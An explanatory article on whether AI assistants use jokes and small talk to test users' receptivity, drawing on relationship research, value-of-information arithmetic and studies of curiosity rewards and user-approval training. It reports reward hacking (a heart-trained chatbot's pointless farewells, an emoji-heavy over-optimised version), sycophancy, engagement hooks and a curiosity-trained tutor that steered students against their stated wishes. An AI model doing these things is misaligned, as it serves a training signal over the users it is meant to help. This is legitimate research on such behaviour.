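# Do AI assistants test how receptive users are with small jokes and friendly remarks?

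## What a social bid is and what would make it a test

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often add things to their replies that nobody asked for: a joke, a compliment, a chatty aside, or a question about the user's weekend. People make such remarks to one another too, sometimes partly to find out how the other person will take them. There is little direct evidence on whether assistants' remarks ever serve this purpose, but research in psychology, linguistics and machine learning makes the question precise enough to investigate.

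In an invented example, a user pastes in a spreadsheet formula that keeps returning an error. The assistant explains that one column stores its numbers as text, gives the fix, and jokes that the column has been impersonating numbers with some success. If the user replies, "Ha, it fooled me for two days. Now the totals are off," the assistant fixes the totals, carries the joke a little further and asks what the spreadsheet is for. A few messages later the two are bantering. If the user writes only "Fixed. Totals are off now," the assistant fixes the totals in two sentences and makes no more jokes.

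The task and the assistant are the same in both versions, but the user replies differently to one optional joke, and the tone differs from then on. The transcript shows only that the user's reply made a difference. The exchange looks like a test with two outcomes, but we don't know why the assistant made the joke.

A *social bid* is a small remark that invites a social reply and that the task does not need, such as a joke, a compliment, a personal question or a comment in a familiar tone. *Receptivity* is how willing a user is to respond in kind. *Probing* means making a bid at least partly to learn from the reply how to behave later. A bid that happens to yield this information is not probing if it was made only for other reasons.

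A model's joke would count as a test in either of two cases. The model might work out during the conversation that the user's reaction will be useful, or training might have strengthened a habit of joking because the reactions helped the model write better replies later on. Neither case requires a conscious plan. If the habit has some other origin and the model isn't joking to get a useful reaction, the joke isn't a test, even if the reaction reveals a lot about the user.

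### How people sound each other out

The word "bid" comes from research on marriage. For *Dysfunctional Marital Conflict and Everyday Marital Interaction*, Gottman and Driver (2005) filmed newlywed couples for twelve hours each in an apartment set up as a laboratory. Throughout the day, the couples made "bids for emotional connection", but they showed very little of the mutual self-disclosure that Gottman and Driver had expected intimacy to consist of. Gottman and Driver ranked the bids by how much response the person making them asks for. A bid for attention ("There's a pretty boat") ranks lowest, play, humor and affection rank higher, and an invitation to self-disclosure, such as asking what bread the other person ate as a child, ranks highest. The partner can turn toward the bid, turn away by ignoring it, or turn against it with irritation.

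These replies are correlated with how the couple behaves elsewhere. When husbands ignored more bids over dinner, wives were more often angry or defensive in a separate discussion of a disagreement (a correlation of 0.44), but three other links that Gottman and Driver predicted between partners' behavior were too weak to support their predictions. According to the Gottman Institute's *An Introduction to Emotional Bids and Trust*, newlyweds who were still married six years later had turned toward each other 86 percent of the time in the laboratory, against 33 percent for those who had divorced. A marriage already in trouble could produce both the ignored bids and the divorce, so the figures do not prove that replies to bids affect a marriage. *Bids for Emotional Connection in Couples Therapy* reports Gottman's point that a partner who keeps getting no response eventually stops making bids,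 and this point matters more for assistants.

A social bid can reveal how receptive someone is without being meant as a test. Someone who says "There's a pretty boat" probably just likes the boat, even though the response shows whether their spouse is listening.

Other human remarks are tests in the full sense. In 1984 the communication researchers Leslie Baxter and William Wilmot described "secret tests", which people use to find out where a relationship stands without discussing it openly. A textbook chapter, Milne Publishing's *The Dark Side of Interpersonal Communication*, lists seven of them. They range from nearly open questions to the "triangle test", in which someone mentions a rival and watches for jealousy. The "indirect suggestion" is the closest to the spreadsheet joke. One partner jokes about marriage or children and takes laughter or flirting as a sign that the other is interested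 in something more serious. This meets the definition of probing because the person joking wants to learn something specific and has a use for the answer.

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) uses game theory to explain why someone might joke instead of asking. Its example is a driver who has run a red light and doesn't know whether the police officer is corrupt. If the driver says nothing, either kind of officer will write a ticket. If the driver openly offers a bribe, a corrupt officer will accept it and let the driver go, but an honest one will make an arrest. A veiled bribe ("maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here") also works on a corrupt officer, but an honest one will just write the ticket, because he could never prove the bribe in court.

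If the bribe costs *b*, the ticket *t* and an arrest *a*, and a share *q* of officers are honest, then silence costs *t*, an open bribe costs *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* on average, and a veiled bribe costs *qt* + (1 − *q*)*b*. For illustration, with a $50 bribe, a $200 ticket, an arrest equivalent to losing $5,000 and half the officers honest, silence costs $200, the open bribe $2,525 and the veiled bribe $125. The veiled bribe is the best choice only if corrupt officers act on vaguer language than honest ones do. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds of officer respond to directness in the same way, and the chance that they act rises linearly with it, the driver does best either to stay silent or to be blunt.

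In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker also describe a driver who gradually moves from remarking on the beautiful morning, to apologizing and praising the police, to offering to settle things on the spot, "probing the reaction" at each step. This is a clear example of probing, because the driver uses the reaction to each remark to judge whether the next one is safe. Lee and Pinker call such a person a Strategic Speaker, someone who wants deniability while unsure whether the listener is cooperative or hostile.

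The analogy with an assistant holds only in part. A joke that falls flat does little harm, much like the hint to the honest officer. But people hint largely because asking outright is dangerous or, as with a diner who hopes to buy a table from a head waiter, because a refusal would be awkward. An assistant could ask whether the user wants a lighter tone with little risk. Pinker and colleagues also point out that people use innuendo even when both sides know what it means, because a veiled offer lets two friends stay friends after a refusal. So an indirect remark, even from a person, doesn't prove that the speaker is trying to learn something.

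In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Humor* (2009), Li, Griskevicius and colleagues propose that people joke to show interest in a relationship and to gauge the other person's interest at little risk. In one of their experiments, 308 students each watched a scripted speed date in which a man either joked or kept up a lively conversation without jokes, and a woman responded either warmly or flatly. The students then rated how much interest the woman conveyed, on a seven-point scale. After jokes, the warm response scored 5.37 and the flat one 2.06, a gap of about 3.3 points. After ordinary conversation, the scores were 4.53 and 2.51, a gap of about 2.0. This suggests that a reply to a joke reveals more about a person's interest than a reply to ordinary conversation.

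That is the best reason to think a joke would make a good probe, but it comes from students judging actors, and nobody measured anyone's real interest. Another of the experiments shows how an assistant could misread a user's response. Li and colleagues randomly paired recorded introductions with photographs on a mock dating site, and participants found the person they already preferred funnier than the one they had ranked last (5.51 against 4.60 on a nine-point scale). Laughter partly reflects how much the listener already likes the speaker. Similarly, a user who plays along with the spreadsheet joke may just be pleased that the formula works, and may have no particular taste for jokes.

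The main rival to this account is the idea that humor evolved to show off intelligence or good genes to possible mates. A later study, *Laughter and ratings of funniness in speed-dating* (2023), found no support for that idea, which slightly supports the signaling account but doesn't confirm it.

Users can also test the assistant. Part of the literature review in *Pragmatically speaking* (Monroe, 2026), a thesis on humor in conversations with AI, covers people who playfully test a system's intelligence. A user's joking reply may be this kind of test rather than an invitation to banter.

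### Three places where an experiment could happen

People who suspect an assistant of experimenting on them may have any of three quite different things in mind.

In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users one version of a product and other users another version, then compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the maker of ChatGPT does this. Before a release, staff try a candidate model on a small number of users and look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the candidate is chattier than the old model, this is an experiment on chattiness. The staff learn from it, but the model that made the joke need not take the user's reaction into account, and a single curt reply has little effect on the average.

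Training is also a sort of experiment, carried out over a great many answers. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a great deal of human writing, and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and developers use those judgments to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. The assistant writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Companies usually combine several scores. OpenAI names correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and in an April 2025 update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

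If raters enjoy a joke, RLHF makes jokes more common for everyone, including users who dislike them. Whether it could also teach an assistant to test users with jokes depends on the *horizon*, the number of future turns that count towards the reward. If the score covers only one reply, nothing the user writes afterwards can affect it. Training can favor a joke for what it reveals about the user only if the score also covers later replies in which the assistant uses that information.

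The remaining place a test could happen is within a single conversation, and only there could the spreadsheet joke be a test of this particular user. An A/B test or a round of training may explain why the assistant jokes at all, but neither would mean that the assistant is checking how receptive anyone is.

The user's reply can affect the assistant's later behavior in three ways. The fastest is through the conversation itself. A language model bases each reply on everything in the conversation so far, so "Fixed. Totals are off now." shapes the next answer without changing the model, and the effect normally ends with the conversation. Stored memory is slower. Some assistants save notes about a user, such as a preference for short answers, and add them to later conversations. OpenAI reports cases in which memory worsened the effects of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with a user at the expense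 of accuracy or the user's interests), but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Retraining is the slowest. A company may use conversations or ratings to train its next model, and one person's reaction then has a tiny effect on how the assistant treats everyone.

### Four explanations of the same joke

The simplest explanation is that human writing is full of jokes and pleasantries, so a model trained to predict it will produce them too. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, offers some indirect support. Zhao gave language models 208 short scenarios about feedback on someone's performance or creative work and had them choose among phrases such as "was good" and "wasn't terrible". The choices of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, had a correlation of 0.66 with people's choices before it was trained to be an assistant and 0.73 afterwards, so it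 had most of this tact before that training. The models are old by now, and the task tested tactful criticism, not jokes. Zhao also found that when models wrote freely, they relied on hedging and other distancing forms of politeness where people would have built rapport, so they don't imitate people exactly.

An assistant may also joke because training rewarded that style of writing. The clearest case on record is that of OpenAI's models, which from GPT-5.1 onwards put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors more and more often, and users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff checked, this reward tended to score answers containing the creature words higher than answers to the same problem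 without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction, and GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned them more than its predecessor did. OpenAI's explanation doesn't refer to what users wrote in reply. Mentioning goblins is a verbal tic and hardly an invitation to chat, so the parallel with social bids is loose. Still, a playful manner can evidently arise and spread without being a way to learn anything about the user.

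Under *reactive adaptation*, the assistant adjusts to the user's replies but did not make the bid in order to learn from them. A curt or cheerful message makes an answer in the same tone more likely. This can easily combine with the explanations above. In the spreadsheet example, trained style explains the joke and reactive adaptation explains the change of tone, so nothing is left for probing to explain. That combination is therefore the natural default, and a case for probing has to rest on behavior that the combination doesn't explain.

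The fourth explanation is probing, which adds the claim that the assistant joked partly because of the reply it expected. Probing is hard to separate fully from imitation. Some of the people whose writing went into the training data joked to test how receptive someone was, and a model that copies them may reproduce both the joke and the watchful follow-up without using the reply for any purpose of its own.

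### Signs that would favor probing

Four observations would count in favor of probing, though with unequal force.

1. The assistant makes more bids when it does not know the user. Someone who already knows the answer has no need of a test. The comparison needs care, because an assistant that knows a user enjoys jokes has a perfectly good reason to make them. What would be telling is a rate of joking with strangers that is higher than their probable liking for jokes can explain.

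2. It makes more bids when it expects a long conversation. Learning that a user likes banter is worth something only if there are replies left in which to use it, so a prober should joke early and lose interest towards the end. An *engagement hook*, a remark that extends the conversation or encourages a return visit beyond what the user asked for, makes most sense at the point where the user is about to leave.

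3. It makes fewer bids after a rebuff. On its own this is weak evidence, since reactive adaptation predicts exactly the same thing, and so does imitation if people give up on bids that get no response. Its absence tells us more. An assistant that keeps joking through a run of curt replies is not using what it has supposedly learned.

4. An internal or written reason mentions learning about the user. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can also examine the activity inside a model. A note to the effect that a light remark will show how formal this person wants to be would be the nearest thing to direct evidence. It would still need support from behavior, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what produced its answer.

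An experimenter can vary how well the assistant knows the user and how long the conversation will last. The same model can be given the same spreadsheet question with or without a saved note about the user's tastes, and with or without a statement that twenty more questions will follow. If the number of jokes stays the same across all these versions, trained style is the better explanation. If the model jokes more when it has no note about the user and is told that more questions will follow, trained style alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Imitation still might, since people also tend to make more small talk with a stranger they will be spending the day with.

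## When testing a user pays: the decision theory

A joke that is more likely to annoy a user than please them can still be sensible if the assistant learns from the reply how to write the rest of the conversation. Whether the joke is worth the risk depends mostly on how clearly the reply shows the user's reaction and how many turns are left. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this.

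### A losing joke that pays later

Suppose half of all users welcome jokes, and the assistant can't tell in advance which ones do. In each turn it either jokes or writes plainly. A joke is worth +1 with a user who welcomes it and −2 with one who doesn't, while writing plainly is worth 0 with everyone. A single joke is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so in a one-turn conversation the assistant should write plainly.

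Now suppose the user's reply always shows whether they like jokes. From the second turn on, the assistant can joke with the users who like it and write plainly to the others, which gains 0.5 per turn on average. Over a conversation of *T* turns, opening with a joke is worth −0.5 + 0.5(*T* − 1), which is zero for two turns and positive for longer conversations.

The 0.5 per later turn is the *value of information*, the expected gain in later decisions from learning something now. It can't be negative, because the assistant can ignore what it has learned. It is zero if no reply from the user would change what the assistant does next.

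Real replies are less clear. Suppose welcoming users play along 60 percent of the time, and the others play along 10 percent of the time, out of politeness. If 50 of 100 users are welcoming, 30 of them and 5 of the others play along, so the chance that a user who plays along is welcoming is 30/35, or 0.86. Of the 65 who don't play along, 20 are welcoming, so the chance falls only to 0.31.

If *p* is the chance that the user welcomes jokes, another joke has an expected value of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. The assistant therefore keeps joking after a playful reply, when each further joke is worth about 0.57, and otherwise stops. Since 35 percent of users reply playfully, each later turn adds an average of 0.35 × 0.57 ≈ 0.2. In a conversation of *T* turns, the opening joke has a total expected value of −0.5 + 0.2(*T* − 1), which is positive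 if there are at least four turns. An assistant that kept learning from later replies would do slightly better in long conversations, but the threshold would still be four turns.

If the assistant counts only the current turn, the second term disappears, so a joke that lowers that turn's expected payoff is never worth making, however much the reply would reveal. This is true even in a long conversation. *Depth or Description?* (2026) demonstrates the same limit with an artificial problem in which the first piece of information is useless until the planner has collected several more. A planner that looks one step too few ahead assigns no value to starting. Adding the missing step raised the average payoff by 0.44, on a scale where the best possible result is below 1. Such problems may be rare in practice.

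People take into account how many choices they have left, at least in laboratory games. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) pools data from the Horizon Task, in which participants choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. Participants were more willing to pick the option they knew less about when they had six choices left than when they had one.

The result of the joke example is sensitive to politeness. If 30 percent or more of the users who dislike jokes play along anyway, a playful reply never raises the assistant's estimate that the user likes jokes above two thirds. The assistant would then write plainly however the user replied, so a single test would have no value, no matter how long the conversation. This is a real possibility, since a user may play along just because they're pleased that the spreadsheet finally works.

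The share of users who like jokes also matters. If only one in ten does, a joke is worth making only in conversations of 19 turns or more, even if the reply shows perfectly clearly whether the user likes jokes. If more than two thirds do, the joke is worth making for its own sake, and the information is an added benefit. Testing is therefore needed to explain a joke only when the joke would not be worth making otherwise.

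### Watching and asking instead

An assistant could also write plainly and wait for the user to joke first. Suppose that after a plain answer, 20 percent of welcoming users make a joke unprompted, against 5 percent of the others. A user who jokes then has a 0.8 chance of being welcoming, and this clue is worth 0.05 per later turn. That is a quarter of the noisy test's value, but waiting involves no loss, so it is the better choice in conversations of up to four turns. If users' later messages offer further clues, waiting remains the better choice beyond four turns.

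Watching people doesn't reveal what they want when nothing prompts them to show it. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 meters per second but was following a self-driving car going 20. After 50 seconds, a car that only watched estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86 meters per second, because the driver had no chance to go faster. A car that alternated between watching and probing estimated it at 23.56. Similarly, a user who gets dry answers may send dry messages back, whatever style of conversation they prefer.

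The assistant could also just ask, "Would you like a lighter tone?" If the question is a small nuisance, worth −0.1, and users answer it accurately, asking is worth −0.1 + 0.5(*T* − 1). Even if the answers were no more reliable than reactions to a joke, asking would still cost less than joking. The joke wins only if people's reactions are much more accurate than what they say about themselves, or if the question annoys them more than a bad joke would. Both can happen, since someone may not know whether they enjoy banter with a chatbot until they have tried it. (Whether asking is also fairer to the user is a separate question.)

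The table gives the expected total for each approach, compared with writing plainly throughout.

| Turns | Joke, clear reply | Joke, noisy reply | Watch for one clue | Ask, accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.45 | 4.4 |

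*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) suggests that the hard part of suiting a user is learning their preferences. When models had to tailor summaries to a particular user, success rates often approached 100 percent if users volunteered their preferences, but were far lower if users only answered what the model asked. Most real users don't volunteer much, so an assistant has to take some initiative to learn what they prefer.

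### A car that tests other drivers

Roboticists have deliberately designed machines to probe people. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues programmed a simulated self-driving car to edge into another driver's lane to find out whether that driver was paying attention.

The car can't observe the driver's state, φ, which is either attentive or distracted. It keeps a belief *b*(φ), the probability of each state, and updates it after every reaction:

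*b*ₜ₊₁(φ) ∝ *b*ₜ(φ) · P(*u*_H | *x*, *u*_R, φ)

The new belief that a driver is in a given state is proportional to the old belief multiplied by how likely a driver in that state was to react as they did (*u*_H) to the car's move (*u*_R) in the traffic situation *x*. The joke example uses the same arithmetic. To predict reactions, Sadigh and colleagues assumed that drivers act in their own interest. They estimated those interests from recorded drives in a simulator, then modeled the distracted driver as less concerned about avoiding collisions.

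The car plans several steps ahead and picks the moves that it expects to score highest on

H(*b*ₜ) − H(*b*ₜ₊₁) + λ · *r*_goal

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit when two states are equally likely and 0 when the state is certain. The first two terms reward the car for becoming less uncertain about the driver. The last term rewards ordinary good driving, such as not crashing, and λ sets its weight.

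Unlike the value of information, this objective rewards knowledge whether or not the car can use it. In the joke example, the noisy test cuts the assistant's uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.79 bits on average. If 45 percent of the users who dislike jokes laughed politely, the test would still reduce uncertainty a little, but the result could no longer change what the assistant did. An assistant with the car's objective might keep testing such users for no benefit to them.

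Sadigh and colleagues tested the car with eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, who sat at a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The drivers either watched the road or played a game on a phone. The car either observed them passively or probed them by edging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into an intersection. Attentive drivers tended to slow down or keep their distance. Distracted drivers tended not to, and when they didn't react, the car backed off. For both groups, the car's estimates of whether a driver was paying attention were significantly more accurate when it probed than when it only observed.

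The study had only eight participants and didn't measure whether they minded being probed. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that people might react badly to it, and that a defensive driver might become more aggressive. So a test can change what it is supposed to measure. Likewise, a user who snaps at an ill-timed joke may have been happy to banter ten minutes earlier.

Probing also outperformed passive watching in a more crowded setting. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a robot move among groups of simulated people to estimate their personalities. Compared with watching, probing lowered the prediction error by 29.2 percent and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9 percent. The researchers also had to make the robot less pushy to keep people comfortable. The −2 for an unwelcome joke represents the same trade-off.

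### A chatbot with a reward for curiosity

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to conversation in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. When a model is scored only at the end of a conversation, it's hard to work out which early question affected the score, so they added a bonus after each turn for learning something about the user.

During training, the model talks to another language model that plays the user, and a reward model scores the whole conversation at the end. A separate "user model" reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to each type of user. If the user's true type is *u*, and the user model's probability for it rises from *b*ₜ(*u*) to *b*ₜ₊₁(*u*) after a reply, the model in training receives the difference as a bonus. Another version uses the difference between the logarithms. A third rewards a fall in the entropy of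 the user model's probabilities, as in Sadigh's car, and doesn't require knowing the user's true type.

Extra rewards that guide training are known as *reward shaping*. A model trained with them might learn to interrogate users just to collect the bonus. One form of shaping avoids this in theory. It assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to each state *s* of the conversation and adds γΦ(*s*ₜ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₜ) to the reward at every turn, where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. Here Φ can be the probability that the user model assigns to the user's true type.

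Adding up the discounted bonuses for a whole conversation cancels every intermediate potential, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As long as Φ counts as zero once the conversation is over, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left, and that was fixed before the model wrote anything. Without discounting, a model that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.86 gains 0.36 on that turn and loses 0.86 at the end, for a total of −0.5. A model that learns nothing loses 0.5 at the end, so its total is the same. Since the total bonus is the same however the model conducts the conversation, whichever approach was best under the main score is still best.

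The bonus therefore can't turn useless probing into the best policy. It makes useful probing easier to find during training, because the reward arrives sooner. This also means the main score alone could favor probing if it covered the whole conversation, although training often covers a shorter span. The guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, which training may never reach, and some of the bonuses Wan and colleagues tried don't have the required form.

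In one experiment the model acted as a health adviser. It could question a simulated user for several turns before recommending an exercise strategy, and it succeeded if the strategy matched the user's hidden profile. The initial model succeeded 54 percent of the time. Ordinary RLHF over whole conversations raised this to 68.5 percent, and the curiosity bonus raised it to as much as 87.5 percent. Wan and colleagues suspect that the model trained without the bonus had memorized links between superficial details and strategies, while those trained with it had learned to ask informative questions.

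In the other experiment, the model taught simulated students who preferred different teaching styles, and Google's Gemini model judged the results. Every bonus based on the student's true type made the lessons fit the student better. Gemini also rated the conversations higher in quality with the logarithmic bonus than without any bonus.

The entropy bonus rewarded certainty rather than accuracy, so the teacher sometimes insisted on hands-on lessons for a student who had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and explain it as an attempt to make the user model confident that the student belongs to one particular type. An assistant similarly rewarded for being sure that a user likes banter could earn the reward by drawing every user into banter.

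Developers can train a model to probe its users, and the probing can improve its help. But this is little evidence about ordinary assistants, because Wan and colleagues had to define the types of user, supply a user model and reward each improvement in its guesses. Their model also learned mostly to ask relevant questions, which is different from making jokes to gauge a user's reaction.

### Do models explore without such training?

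Without a special bonus, an assistant would have to work out for itself that a losing move now can lead to gains later. Machine learning researchers call such moves *exploration*, and usually test for them with a "multi-armed bandit", a game modeled on a row of slot machines. The player can find out which machine pays best only by trying them, which means making some bad pulls.

Language models were poor at this game in 2024. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. In more than 60 percent of runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 pressed the best button only a few times and then never returned to it, even over 500 rounds. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt hinted that it should, listed each button's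 average reward and told it to reason step by step.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still have some of the same weakness. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), most models in 2025 tests settled on an answer too early in open-ended tasks. Models that reason before answering behaved more like people in simple bandit games but still had trouble exploring purposefully in complicated ones. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models explored too little even where information was most valuable. Making their output more random didn't help, because it changed how the choices looked but not the strategy behind them.

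*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these experiments for judging social bids because it separates collecting evidence from using it. Players saw four buttons. One showed red 90 percent of the time, and the other three showed red 50 percent of the time. Players could sample the buttons between 2 and 15 times and then had to identify the 90 percent button. The 46 people who completed the experiment were right in about 61 percent of games, and the best models did about as well. The best possible strategy scores 67.8 percent.

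Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to sample. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from misreading evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. If this pattern carries over to conversation, models should be better at reactive adaptation, which requires reading a user's replies well, than at probing, which requires choosing remarks for what the replies will reveal.

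Strong models can explore when someone tells them to. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps to explore text-based environments, with no task except to gather useful information. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5 percent of the checkpoints on average, and GPT-4.1 reached 49.3 percent. Exploring first raised Claude's success rate on actual tasks by 8.6 percentage points. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any of these, so a failure to explore in the older tests is weak evidence about what the newer models can do.

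Training on ordinary tasks may also teach the skill. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a model that had identified the right choice after two low-cost inspections but went on to inspect all 14 candidates, at a total cost of 134, and scored zero. After training on tasks with hidden rules, it stopped after eight inspections, at a total cost of 27, and scored 0.799. This is one illustrative case, and it concerns gathering facts at a cost. Still, it leaves open the possibility that assistants could become good at probing without being rewarded for probing people.

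Jokes pose a further obstacle because models already have expectations about them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options and changed only the labels. They measured *regret*, which is 0 for a player who always picks the best option and 1 for one who always picks the worst. When the labels were random strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored about 0.15, the same as a standard exploration algorithm. In a clothing recommendation task where the worst option was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to 0.90. Gemini was harder to mislead, but its regret still reached 0.56 in the same task when real-world knowledge about the clothes suggested the wrong choice.

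With only ten runs per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the effect is large. Jokes and compliments are very unlike random strings, because human writing is full of evidence about how people react to them. A model that behaved as Qwen did would joke because people generally like jokes, and would do little to find out whether this user does. Austin and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to try another option after a negative reward than after a positive one, though the effect was weaker in Gemini. In a conversation, an assistant that behaved this way would keep up its usual manner until a user objected.

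## What training on user approval rewards

Training doesn't directly reward ordinary assistants for learning about their users. Much of their manner comes from training on approval, which originally came from paid raters and now also comes from users who click a thumbs-up or leave a heart emoji. Training on these user reactions is called *user-feedback training*, and it could make social bids more common in two ways. First, users may like friendly remarks, so training favors the remarks whether or not they reveal anything about the user. Second, the remarks may show the model what a user likes and help it earn approval later, which would make them probes. There is good evidence for the first effect and very little for the second.

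### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. They do this for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to get more hearts and then tested it on the public.

They chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to stay. When a new user gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up clicks, the odds were 5 percent higher. This is only a correlation, and people who like a chatbot probably both give more hearts and come back more often.

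Han and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict hearts. They used a million examples, each made up of the recent conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label for whether that reply got a heart. Because hearts are rare, they added extra examples with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. The finished model scored a reply with a heart above one without 85 percent of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced among real users. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

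Next they trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. During training, the model wrote four candidate replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score. Each heart score covered only a single reply.

Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table combines results from this A/B test with scores from separate test prompts.

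| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score on test prompts | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28 percent rise amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. That gain is small, but the model's replies became noticeably more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had already given the most hearts, but the same model also served people who wanted help with tasks such as spreadsheets.

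The farewells are an example of *reward hacking*, in which training raises the score in a way the developers did not intend. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The version with the strongest heart reward sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!" each time.

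Both heart-trained versions were warmer than the version without the heart reward, but they asked only about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?". This is evidence against the claim that training on approval always makes a chatbot prolong conversations. It also makes these models unlikely to be testing how receptive users are, since that requires replies and a warm farewell hardly invites one. In one comparison, a user mentions having a bad day. Both answers offer to talk about it, but the ordinary one ends by inviting the user to open up ("What's on your mind?"), while the one with the higher heart score ends with a list of resources.

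Training on hearts also gives a model little reason to be careful with jokes. In the earlier example, an unwelcome joke lowered the reward by twice as much as a welcome one raised it, so it mattered who liked jokes. But a user who hates a joke can only withhold a heart, and would almost certainly not have given one anyway. Suppose a plain reply gets 1 heart per 1,000, while a joke gets 3 per 1,000 from the 40 percent of users who like jokes and none from the rest. The joke averages 1.2 hearts per 1,000, so training favors joking even with strangers, though most users dislike it. The model would joke without needing to learn anything from the user's reaction. Training that also counts thumbs-down clicks would restore some of the penalty.

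### Rewarding the next message

Meta has also trained models on a signal that favors longer conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, and the main reward came from paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. The researchers also built models to predict how users would react, and used two of them to select training examples. One predicted whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and the other whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

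Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (how much people used them, if they used them at all). The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 percent in the first version to about 60 percent in the last.

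More friendliness didn't always help. The twelfth version scored unusually well on the reward model and used far more emojis than earlier versions, but depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward a style that the reward model scored too highly. They changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data, and the emojis became less frequent again.

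One change came close to adding a social bid on purpose. From the tenth version on, the model could send an unrequested picture if it predicted that the picture would enrich the conversation. Together with other improvements, this raised breadth by 2.1 percent over the previous version. The model learned the behavior from human judgments rather than discovering it by itself. Annotators decided when an unrequested picture was appropriate, and developers trained the model on the cases where the annotators agreed.

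The ten-minute signal gives the model an incentive to use engagement hooks, but not to test how receptive users are. Nie and colleagues trained the model on one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so a question could earn credit for getting the user to write back, but not for revealing something that helped the model write a better reply later.

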